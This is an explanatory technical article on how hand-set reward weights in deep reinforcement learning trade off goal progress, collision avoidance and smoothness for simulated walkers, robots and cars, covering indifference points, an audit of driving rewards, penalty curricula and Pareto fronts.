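# How hand-set reward weights trade off goal seeking, collision avoidance and smoothness in deep reinforcement learning agents

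## What is a weighted reward, and how does an agent learn from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect larger rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers use this method to animate virtual crowds, steer robots among pedestrians and control simulated vehicles. In each case, the designer wants the agent to reach its destination, avoid collisions and move smoothly. The learning algorithm accepts only one number per time step, so the designer writes a formula for each aim (a sub-reward), multiplies each sub-reward by a number (its weight) and adds up the results.

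People usually pick the weights by hand. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) lists the reward terms of six earlier papers and describes the common form as a weighted sum with "largely arbitrary coefficients". Yet choosing the coefficients means deciding, for example, whether arriving two seconds earlier justifies a 5% higher risk of bumping into someone.

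### From observation to return

A simulated walker might have to cross a corridor while another group comes the opposite way. The simulation advances in short steps. At each step the walker receives an observation, a list of numbers describing what it can perceive. In *Crowd Simulation by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Won and Lee, 2018), the observation contains the goal's position relative to the walker and three successive depth scans. Each scan measures the distance to the nearest object along each of 20 rays spread over 180 degrees. The action consists of two numbers, a forward speed and a turning rate, and the simulator moves and rotates the walker accordingly for 0.1 seconds.

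The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, here a neural network. Often the network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the program draws an action from it. This randomness lets the agent try different actions. For example, the walker sometimes swerves a little earlier than usual, and the agent learns from the reward whether that helped.

An episode is one run of the simulation, from the starting positions to a reset. Designers set an episode limit, a maximum number of steps, so that a lost walker does not wander for ever. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

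G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, according to a common rule of thumb repeated in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024). Lee and colleagues used γ = 0.95, which gives 20 steps, or two seconds of walking. A reward two seconds away still counts for 36% of its full value, and one five seconds away for about 8%. With γ = 0.99 and the same step length, the horizon would be ten seconds.

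### How a policy-gradient method uses the reward

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected return. Roy's derivation starts from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's part drops out because it does not depend on the network. What remains is the gradient of the log-probability of each action, multiplied by the return. Two refinements reduce the noise. Rewards from before an action say nothing about that action, so the method leaves them out. It also subtracts a baseline, normally the return that a second network, the value network, predicts for the current situation. The result is

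∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) · Aₜ ]

where π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability of action aₜ given observation oₜ, and the advantage Aₜ is the return after the action minus the prediction. Suppose the value network predicts a return of 12 for a walker facing an oncoming pedestrian. The walker steps left and collects 13.5. The advantage is +1.5, and the update makes stepping left more probable in similar situations. Had the walker run into the pedestrian and collected 9, the advantage would have been −3 and the update would have made that action less probable. The update contains only the total. If the step to the left avoided a collision and cost some progress, the two effects have already merged, in the proportion that the weights fix.

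Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Kwiatkowski and colleagues call the de facto standard among methods that learn from freshly collected experience, discourages large policy changes in each round of updates. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and gives no further credit once the ratio has moved beyond a set margin, commonly 20%, in the favoured direction. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, found that standard PPO regularly exceeds this margin. They attribute its success mainly to a better-trained value network. When they gave the plain policy gradient more value-network updates per round, it matched or beat PPO on standard simulated-robot tasks.

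Lee and colleagues used a learner from an older family than PPO's. One network estimates the return of each possible action, and a second network, the policy, shifts its output towards actions with higher estimates. The reward plays the same part in both families.

### Many agents, one network

Training a separate network for each walker in a crowd would be wasteful, so the usual solution is parameter sharing, in which every agent runs a copy of the same policy. *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Fan and colleagues, 2017) describes this method for teams of wheeled robots. Each robot feeds its own laser readings into the policy, carries out its own action and collects its own reward. After the team has gathered about 8,000 steps of experience, PPO updates the shared network on all the robots' data, and the next round begins.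 Long and colleagues trained first with 20 robots in open space and then with 58 in more complicated layouts. After training, the robots need no central computer.

Each walker receives only its own reward. It gains nothing when a neighbour arrives, and it is penalised for a neighbour's collision only if it is the other party. But since all walkers run the same network, changing one reward weight alters the neighbours' behaviour as well as the walker's own. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) still uses this method, with one network for all its simulated cars and an index that lets them act differently. The paper notes that sharing could in principle reduce performance, but reports no loss in its simulations.

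### The reward of Lee, Won and Lee

The 2018 crowd reward has a goal term, a collision term and a smoothness term, and the last of these has two parts.

| Term | Reward at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | w₁ × (previous distance to goal − current distance) | w₁ = 4 |
| Collision | −w₂ if the walker touches anything, otherwise 0 | w₂ = 3 |
| Speed | −w₃ × amount by which speed leaves the range −0.5 to 1.5 m/s | w₃ = 4 |
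| Turning | −w₄ × amount by which turning rate leaves the range −π/4 to π/4 rad/s | w₄ = 1 |

The time step is 0.1 seconds and the discount factor is 0.95. A walker heading straight for its goal at 1.5 m/s covers 0.15 metres per step and earns 0.6. If it touches two neighbours in the same step, it loses 3, because Lee and colleagues count simultaneous collisions as one. The smoothness term penalises speed and turning rate, and is zero when both are within their permitted ranges. Other designers use the same name for a penalty on changes in speed or action.

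One policy trained with this reward handled walkers crossing in a hallway, at a junction and through the middle of a circle, without retuning for each layout. Lee and colleagues judged the results visually comparable to those of two established hand-written methods in most scenarios.

Long and colleagues had used the same form a year earlier, with 2.5 per metre of progress, −15 for a collision, 15 for arrival and a small penalty for turning faster than 0.7 rad/s. Of the possible terms that Kwiatkowski and colleagues list, only progress and the collision penalty occur in all six papers. Robot designers still write rewards this way. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with PPO on a weighted sum of a base reward (weight 1), a progress term (0.03) and a turning penalty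 (0.0075). The base reward also contains hand-set values of 1 for arrival, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle.

### Dense terms, sparse terms and the designer's aim

Progress is a dense reward because the agent receives some, positive or negative, at almost every step. An arrival bonus is sparse. It comes at most once per episode, and an untrained agent moving at random may never earn it. Until the agent does, the bonus provides no information about which way to move. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason for its dense reward, calling a success bonus alone inefficient for long trips. Lee and colleagues left out the arrival bonus and also note that sparse rewards are hard to learn from in settings like theirs.

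Dense terms of this sort are often reward shaping, meaning rewards that the designer adds to guide learning and does not value for their own sake. The designer of a crowd wants walkers to reach their goals, but under the 2018 reward, ignoring discounting, a walker that starts 20 metres from its goal and stops one metre short still collects 76 of the 80 points available for progress. One kind of shaping, potential-based shaping, is proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but a progress term does not automatically qualify as potential-based.

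Some designers explicitly separate the task from the rewards that guide learning. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), the task is to cross the road quickly and safely, and a separate progress reward, labelled as shaping, makes the signal less sparse. The return is a poor measure of success because it combines the task and shaping rewards. Van Der Meer and colleagues instead report arrivals, timeouts, collisions, travel time and the jerkiness of the motion, none of which is computed from the weights.

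### A weight needs a unit and a frequency

In the 2018 reward the progress weight and the speed weight are both 4, but the two terms do not matter equally. If a walker already moving towards its goal at the 1.5 m/s limit goes 0.1 m/s faster, it gets 0.01 metres closer per step, which adds 0.04 to the reward. The speed penalty for the same change is 0.4, ten times as much. The progress weight multiplies the distance gained in a step, which depends on the step's length, while the speed weight multiplies the excess speed itself. If the designer halved the step to 0.05 seconds and kept the same weights, the penalty would be twenty times the gain. The discount factor also applies per step, so leaving it unchanged would shrink the effective horizon from two seconds to one. The weights depend on the units too. With distances in centimetres, the progress weight would have to be 0.04 to describe the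 same task.

The formula for a reward term can make its weight even harder to interpret. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) scores whole planned paths, with a weight of 3 for progress and −5 for collision. Its collision term is the fraction of points on the path that lie inside an obstacle, so a path with one such point in twenty loses 0.25, while two metres of progress earn 6. The dense reward for long trips mentioned above has a progress weight of 100, but this multiplies the change in an exponential function of the distance to the goal. Moving from 20 metres away to 19 earns about 0.19, and moving from two metres to one earns about 17.

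How often a penalty applies matters as much as its size. The pedestrian model subtracts 120 from the reward once if a vehicle hits the pedestrian, and 0.02 at every 0.1-second step for time spent. The collision penalty is 6,000 times larger, but the time penalty applies ten times a second, so ten minutes of waiting add up to one collision, ignoring discounting. Comparing weights across papers is nearly meaningless without accounting for how often each one applies.

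### Scaling all the weights together

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies every reward by c, and therefore the return of every policy too. Policies that earned 50 and 40 now earn 50c and 40c, so the best policy stays the same. The weights 4, 3, 4 and 1 thus describe the same task as 40, 30, 40 and 10.

Multiplying every reward by a constant c can still change training. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) derives the effect on the gradients. The policy gradient is multiplied by c, because the advantage scales with c and the log-probabilities do not depend on it. The value network learns by reducing a squared error, so its gradient is proportional to the error times the sensitivity of the predictions to the network's parameters. Once the predictions have caught up with the larger rewards, both factors scale with c and the gradient scales with c², so rewards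 ten times larger make it a hundred times larger.

This imbalance can harm learning because many PPO programs cap the combined size of the two gradients to keep updates stable, and a very large value gradient then leaves little room for the policy gradient. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that adding a constant to every reward made learning highly ineffective in this way, so the two networks and their caps had to be separated. By contrast, in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), multiplying all rewards by a suitable constant more than doubled PPO's average score on three simulated walking tasks. The paper suggests that the constant may bring the rewards into line with the value network's initial guesses. That would fit the finding of Wang and colleagues that value estimates are the weak point of these methods, though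 the 2020 experiments do not settle the cause.

Many PPO programs also rescale the advantages in each batch. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is meant to make updates insensitive to the size of the rewards. Rescaling removes c from the policy's update, but c still affects the value network's update unless the program also normalises the value targets.

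The rule about the best policy has one exception. Some algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the quantity they maximise, to keep the agent exploring. Roy points out that the balance between this bonus and the return depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every weight by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing the bonus by ten, which changes the best policy.

Without such a bonus, one weight is always redundant. A designer with three terms, for progress, collision and smoothness, can fix the progress weight at 1, and only two ratios affect which policy is best. The 2018 reward splits smoothness in two and so has three ratios relative to progress: 0.75 for collision, 1 for speed and 0.25 for turning. These ratios also have units, so the first means that one step in collision cancels 0.75 metres of progress. For Long and colleagues the figure is 6 metres. *Human-Human & Human-Robot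 Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) again sets the progress weight at 4 but sets the collision penalty at 20, which gives 5 metres, nearly seven times the 2018 value.

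## How much delay will an agent accept to avoid one collision?

The ratio of two reward weights shows how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of another. Under the 2018 crowd reward, for example, 0.75 metres of progress cancel one step in collision. A designer would usually rather know how long an agent will wait to let someone pass. That time depends on the discount factor, the distance left to walk and how long the collision lasts, as well as on the weights.

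### A worked example with the 2018 weights

The following calculation applies the weights from the paper by Lee and colleagues to a simple case, and does not appear in the paper itself. A walker stands 10 metres from its goal, and someone is about to cross its path. The walker can set off at 1.5 m/s and touch the other person for one step, or it can stand still until the way is clear. The assumptions are that the collision does not slow the walker, nothing else happens on the way and the rewards stop at the goal.

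Walking earns 0.6 per step, and the trip takes about 67 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a clear trip is worth

0.6 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁷) / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 11.6

If the walker sets off at once, the collision penalty of 3 reduces its return from 11.6 to 8.6. Waiting k steps avoids the collision but multiplies the return of 11.6 by 0.95ᵏ. The two choices give the same return when 11.6 × 0.95ᵏ = 8.6, which gives k ≈ 5.8. Waiting is therefore better only up to about six steps, or 0.6 seconds. If the other person needs a full second to get out of the way, the walker gets a higher return by walking into them.

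The penalty applies at every step of contact, so a longer collision reduces the reward much more. Avoiding two steps of contact justifies a wait of up to 14 steps, three steps justifies 26 and four justifies 62. Five steps of contact reduce the reward by 13.6, more than the whole trip is worth, so the walker would do better never to set off. The acceptable wait also grows as the walker nears its goal, because less reward is left to postpone. At 2 metres from the goal, avoiding a one-step collision justifies a wait of up to 14 steps, and within about 0.8 metres it justifies a wait of any length.

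### The discount factor sets the price of delay

Waiting delays the progress reward but does not reduce it, so it lowers the agent's return only through discounting. If n steps of walking remain, the first step of delay lowers the discounted return by 0.6 × (1 − γⁿ). The table repeats the 10-metre example with other discount factors and the same weights.

| Discount factor | Value of a clear trip | Cost of the first step of delay | Longest wait to avoid a one-step collision |
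|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11.6 | 0.58 | 6 steps (0.6 s) |
| 0.99 | 29.3 | 0.29 | 11 steps (1.1 s) |
| 0.999 | 38.7 | 0.04 | 81 steps (8 s) |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | no limit |

Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.999 so that the agent plans further ahead also makes it willing to accept about fourteen times as much delay to avoid one collision, even if the collision weight stays the same.

The last row follows from the form of the progress term. Without discounting, the progress rewards add up to

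4 × [(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T)] = 4 × (d₀ − d_T)

where d is the distance to the goal at each step. Every intermediate distance cancels. A walker that starts 10 metres away and arrives collects 40, whether it walks straight, waits a minute or goes around the block. Any metres it loses on a detour cost 4 each and earn 4 each when it regains them. A detour therefore costs no progress reward, provided the walker still arrives before the episode limit. Discounting restores some pressure to hurry, but Lee and colleagues still found that their walkers did not always take the shortest or quickest route, and they attribute this to the form of the progress term.

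Many designers penalize time directly by subtracting a small constant at every step. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for a robot arm that reaches past pillars, so the arm has to trade path length against safety. With a step penalty and no discounting, the break-even delay in steps is the collision penalty divided by the step penalty. For example, a 2018 reward for crossing road junctions subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, so one collision is equivalent to a delay of 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds. But episodes in the simpler version of that task last at most 20 seconds, so a car that never moves loses only 1 in step penalties and misses a bonus of 1 for crossing.

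Other rewards set the trade-off in different units. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a simulated car gains 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches on its route. It loses C × (1 + 0.1v) if it collides with another vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1 that differs between agents. At 10 m/s, a car with C = 0.5 loses 1 in a collision, the value of four waypoints. At the same speed, a car with C near 1 loses the value of about eight waypoints, and a car with C near 0 receives almost no penalty. The designers randomised the weights because they wanted varied traffic.

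### When the collision is only a risk

Usually the agent does not know whether a collision will happen. It faces a choice between staying put, with a predictable result, and setting out on a trip that may succeed or fail. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, test a reward function by finding the success probability at which these two choices have equal returns. They call it the indifference point, and it is the value of p that solves

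G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each outcome. Rearranging gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Suppose that success earns 10, staying put 0 and a crash −5. The agent then gains by setting out whenever its chance of success exceeds p = 5/15, or one third. It therefore accepts a risk of crashing of almost two in three, even though the reward correctly ranks success first and the crash last. Knox makes the same point in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a crash worth −50. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, compared with 0 for staying put.

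A designer can also start from an acceptable risk and work back to the penalty. If staying put earns 0 and success earns S, the penalty that makes a crash probability of q just acceptable is S × (1 − q)/q. With S = 10, the penalty is 90 for one crash in ten trips, 990 for one in a hundred, and 9,999,990 for one in a million.

Many training programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, and this can remove most of such a large penalty. Knox gives the example of a reward of +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the program clips to the range from −1 to 1, the collision penalty shrinks to −1. The acceptable risk then rises from about one crash in a million trips to one in two, a change that can't be seen in the reward function as written.

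The return from staying put matters as much as the collision penalty. *X-NavDP* (2026), which trains several kinds of robot to navigate indoors, subtracts 0.025 from the reward at every simulator step and adds a penalty when a robot moves less than 0.2 metres in six seconds. Such penalties discourage standing still, but they also make risky trips more attractive. If staying put earned −2 instead of 0 in the example above, the indifference point would fall from one third to one fifth, and the agent would accept trips with up to an 80% chance of a crash.

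### An audit of driving rewards

In an audit posted in 2021 and revised in 2022, Knox and colleagues applied these tests to published rewards for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they relied mostly on correspondence with the papers' authors. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth task, collisions appeared to be impossible.

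The first test compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. One was the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 per metre of progress, while the weight on collision damage is 0.00002. On a one-kilometre drive, a car that crashes halfway receives about 501, after small adjustments for speed and for leaving its lane, while a parked car receives 0. In another of the seven, a car received about 5 for every tenth of a second at its best speed and lost 10 for a collision, so about two tenths of a second at that speed offset the collision penalty.

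Crashing can also earn a higher return than waiting when the penalty for delay is too large. One reward function from 2020 subtracted 50 for a collision but also penalised the car at every step for driving below its desired speed. Knox and colleagues estimated that sitting still until the time limit gave a return of about −3,700, while crashing halfway gave about 175. Crashing would still have earned the higher return if the collision penalty had been twenty times as large.

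The 2018 crowd reward fails the same test. Ignoring discounting, a walker that covers half of a 10-metre trip and then touches someone for one step collects 20 − 3 = 17, while one that never moves collects 0. This may be acceptable for animated pedestrians, since brushing someone's shoulder is less serious than a car crash, but a designer cannot reuse the weights for vehicles.

Two driving rewards passed the first test, and for these Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point. The junction reward mentioned earlier gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for success, so p = 0.835. It favours driving even if about one trip in six ends in a crash. The other reward, for driving through crowds, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed. Its indifference point is 0.962, or about one crash in 26 trips. (The paper prints a crash return of −516 for this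 reward, but its formula gives about −2,340, and only the second figure yields the reported 0.962.)

Knox and colleagues converted these results into distance driven per collision to compare them with human drivers, which gave 0.11 and 1.02 kilometres for the two rewards. They used drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 as a rough lower bound on the driving safety that American society tolerates, and estimated their collision rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers.

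The exact factor is unreliable because the two tasks cover only about 20 and 40 metres, which makes the distances per collision depend heavily on assumed trip lengths, and because the human figures count only collisions that the police recorded. One of the seven rewards that failed the first test also came from a racing game, for which road safety is the wrong standard. But the rate of one crash in 26 trips does not depend on the conversion to kilometres, and it would be unacceptable for a human driver.

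The audit also assumes no discounting, although nearly all the papers trained their agents with it. Knox defends this choice by distinguishing the task's discount factor, which determines how people should score a drive, from the learning algorithm's, which makes training more stable. People consider a crash just as bad at the end of a trip as at the start, so Knox recommends scoring episodes without discounting. The training discount still affects what the agent learns. With a factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a penalty 23 seconds away counts for 10% of its full size, and one a minute away for about 0.2%. An agent deciding whether to set off therefore gives almost no weight to a crash late in the trip, but gives it nearly full weight once it is imminent.

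### Rewards since the audit

No one appears to have repeated this audit on rewards from 2025 or 2026, so the seven-in-nine result covers only older papers. Later work suggests that the problem remains. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that a hand-set collision penalty is often hard to interpret because its effect depends heavily on the other rewards. They also note that a car stuck behind an obstacle may get a higher total reward by crashing into it than by waiting and accumulating penalties for lack of progress.

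The indifference test also applies to the reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). A successful trip earns 25, and the penalty is 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A stationary car earns nothing from the speed and progress terms. Counting only the rewards at the end of a trip, an agent would be indifferent between driving and staying still when its chance of success is 10/35 if the risk is hitting a vehicle, or 15/40 if the risk is hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It would therefore prefer to drive with up to a 71% chance of hitting a vehicle, or a 62% chance of hitting a person. Including the speed and progress rewards would raise these percentages, since a moving car collects them before it crashes. The calculation leaves out any other part of the method that restrains risk.

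Designers still describe collision penalties by their intended effect. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) assigns a large penalty so that avoiding collisions will dominate every other objective, and tunes its reward values empirically. Whether the penalty dominates depends on how much reward the car can earn before a crash and how much it loses by waiting. The indifference calculation would check this with little computation.

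*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a score. A person ranks several outcomes, including gambles such as a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The score measures how well that ranking agrees with a ranking by expected return, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for full agreement. Since returns depend on discounting, the score applies to a reward and a discount factor together. In a study with 11 practitioners, those with access to the score picked rewards that produced good policies 41% more often. The task was a small test problem about finding food and water, so the study does not show how well the score works for driving.

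Researchers can also estimate an exchange rate from an agent's behaviour, which helps when the reward is unknown or training has not fully optimised it. *Ethics2vec* (2025) compares ten driving controllers by how much they increase accident risk to reduce the risk of arriving late. The most aggressive controllers increase accident risk a lot for a small gain in punctuality.

### Would a realistic penalty stop the agent from moving?

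The main objection to demanding realistic penalties, which Knox and colleagues raise themselves, is that agents could not learn under them. An untrained agent crashes often, so if the penalty is large, it correctly learns that its current driving is too dangerous. It then stops moving and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

If success is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, an agent that crashes on nine trips in ten earns more reward by staying put once the collision penalty exceeds about 1.1. That limit rises to 10 for an agent that crashes on one trip in two, and to 990 for one that crashes on one in a hundred. Trained agents can crash far more often than one trip in a hundred. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), adding risk terms to a driving reward lowered the collision rate from 42.5% to 35.5% in one traffic setting. Even if every other trip succeeded, an agent with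 the lower rate would earn more by staying parked under any penalty above about 18.

Much smaller penalties have stopped agents from moving. In *IMAGINE* (2026), teams of agents trained to explore buildings learned to stay still when a collision brought a penalty of 3 and ended the episode.

Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can choose a penalty that reflects the acceptable risk, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the chosen value as the agent improves. They treat the temporary reduction as a form of reward shaping. Once it ends, the best policy is the one the designer intended. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

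Ota, Jha and colleagues (2019) had already used a rising penalty to train a six-joint robot arm in *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning*. The arm first learned to reach its target with no collision penalty, which they then introduced and gradually increased. Each increase changes the returns that the value network is trained to predict, and the network's errors can steer the policy towards a poor solution. To counter this, they stored the best collision-free episodes and trained the policy to imitate the stored action wherever the value network predicted a higher return for it than for the policy's own action.

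Other designers have made training stricter as it proceeds. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) multiplies all penalties on a walking robot's movement by a factor that rises from 0 to 1, because the robot could otherwise learn to stand still. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the agent explore freely in the first stage and adds a collision penalty of 0.5 in the second. In *SEA-Nav* (2026), the probability that a collision will end the episode rises as a four-legged robot gets better at reaching its goals, so early collisions do not cut short its exploration.

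*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test. A simulated mobile robot first learned from rewards for progress and arrival alone. Once the policy had learned to choose actions with high estimated values from the value network, the program added reward terms for speed, smoothness and staying near a planned path. Robots trained in two stages reached their goals more often than robots trained on the full reward throughout, and the advantage grew with the weight on the added terms. In separate tests on standard control tasks, resetting the networks between stages removed much of the benefit, while discarding the stored experience made little difference. This suggests the first stage helps mainly by producing a policy that can already do the task.

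These results only partly support the reply. Freitag and colleagues left out the collision penalty rather than raising it, because in their trials it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy. An agent that crashed still forfeited the arrival bonus of 100. They also cite an earlier driving study that found staged rewards largely ineffective, and in some of their own environments a policy that succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second.

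None of these experiments used a collision penalty close to ten million times the reward for a step. With a penalty that large, the value network would have to predict ordinary rewards of about 1 alongside rare losses in the millions. An agent that crashed once in a million trips would also need about a million trips, on average, to receive the penalty once. Knox and colleagues leave learning from a reward that passes their tests to future work.

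## Why can a small change in one weight switch the whole behaviour?

At an indifference point, two choices have equal expected returns, so a slight change in one weight can determine which earns more. Agents trained on either side of that point may behave completely differently, even though their reward weights are almost identical.

### Policies as points

Suppose a designer runs a policy many times and averages its total on each sub-reward. These averages place the policy at a point in a space with one dimension per sub-reward, so the 2018 crowd reward needs four dimensions. If all the sub-rewards share one discount factor, the expected return is

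J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + w₄J₄

where J₁ is the policy's average total on the first sub-reward before weighting, and so on. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) expresses the same fact by calling a policy's value linear in the reward function. The weights define a direction in this space, and the best policy is the one whose point lies furthest in that direction. Changing a weight turns the direction but leaves the points where they are.

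An example with invented numbers and only two dimensions, time and collisions, can show the effect. A walker can rush straight through a crowd, weave between people or wait for a gap. Its score is minus the time in seconds, minus the collision weight w times the number of collisions.

| Policy | Time | Collisions | Score at w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 3.5 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 10 s | 2.0 | **−12.0** | **−16.0** | −17.0 | −22.0 |
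| Weaving | 14 s | 1.2 | −15.2 | −17.6 | −18.2 | −21.2 |
| Waiting | 16 s | 0.2 | −16.2 | −16.6 | **−16.7** | **−17.2** |

Rushing scores best when 10 + 2.0w is less than 16 + 0.2w, which is true when w is below 3.33. Above that value, waiting scores best. Weaving never scores best, because it beats rushing only when w is above 5 and beats waiting only when w is below 2.

Raising w from 0.5 to 3 therefore does not change the best behaviour. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simpler case, an agent on a line whose reward is c times its position. The agent goes right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so a small change in c matters only near zero. In the crowd example, raising w from 3.3 to 3.4 cuts collisions by 90% and makes the trip 60% longer. But the best return only falls from −16.60 to −16.68, so a designer who watches only the return would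 miss the switch. Crowd simulations show a similar threshold in the weight on walking speed.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this contrast. If the reward changes by at most ε at every step, the best achievable return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when the discount factor γ is 0.95. The best policy has no such limit and can change abruptly wherever two actions are nearly tied. The paper focuses on language models, but the proof covers reinforcement learning in general.

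### Why no weight selects weaving

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does at least as well on every sub-reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Rushing, weaving and waiting are all on it, since weaving causes fewer collisions than rushing and takes less time than waiting.

A policy can be on the Pareto front and still never be selected by a weighted sum. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them, here a triangle. Positive weights can select only points on the side of the hull that faces less time and fewer collisions, here the straight line from rushing to waiting. At 14 seconds, that line is at 0.8 collisions. Weaving also takes 14 seconds but causes 1.2 collisions, so no positive weights can select it. If it caused only 0.6, it would score best for any w between 2.86 and 5.

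Every point on the line corresponds to a random mixture of rushing and waiting. A walker that tosses a coin at the edge of the crowd to choose between them takes 13 seconds and causes 1.1 collisions on average. Both figures are lower than for weaving, so weaving is no longer Pareto-optimal if the designer allows mixtures and cares only about averages.

But the designer may care about each crossing rather than the average. Suppose a crossing is acceptable only if it takes less than 15 seconds and involves fewer than two collisions. If rushing always causes two collisions and waiting always takes 16 seconds, the coin-tossing walker never makes an acceptable crossing, while the weaving walker often does. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same distinction with a commuter. The average matters if the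 employer is flexible, because early days can make up for late ones, but each journey matters if the employer fines every late arrival.

Mixing can also be unacceptable when one of the options does serious harm. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam controller that sometimes opens the gates and floods a nearby town, which good average results would not justify. They also expect patients to object to a treatment plan that picks their medicines at random.

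### Which trade-offs can weighted sums reach?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents with several conflicting rewards. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine those rewards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves what such sums can achieve in tasks with finitely many states and actions and a fixed length. If policies may act at random, the attainable points fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, and positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. If policies must be deterministic, weighted sums can miss some of them, as they miss weaving. The weights must also be positive because with w = 0, for example, the agent has no reason to prefer the safer of two equally fast policies.

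Even when a mixture of policies can maximise a weighted sum, the designer may not be able to select that mixture by setting the weight. At w = 3.33, rushing, waiting and every mixture of the two score −16.67, so the reward does not determine which one the algorithm learns. At every other value of w, a pure policy scores highest. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend minimising the largest weighted shortfall instead, with each objective measured against its best achievable value. In the three-policy example, with a weight of 1 on time, this rule selects weaving for collision weights between about 2.2 and 6. However, their learning algorithms work only when random policies are allowed, and their work leaves the deterministic case unsolved.

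The jumps between policies need not be large. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study tasks that run indefinitely and have a cost per step. They prove that the front consists of flat pieces with a deterministic policy at each corner, and that neighbouring corners differ in the action for exactly one state. In their example, a sensor decides when to spend energy on sending an update. Each corner corresponds to a different threshold for sending, so moving to a neighbouring corner is a small adjustment. But one decision, such as whether to enter the crowd at all, can also determine the rest of a trip.

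Some algorithms add a bonus for randomness, which makes the switch more gradual. Xu proves that the policy then changes continuously with the reward, with some loss of performance. For a single choice among the three ways of crossing, a bonus with weight 1 makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its score. Raising w from 3 to 4 then lowers the probability of rushing from 57% to 21%, instead of from 100% to zero. But the walker also weaves on about one crossing in ten, even though weaving has the lowest score.

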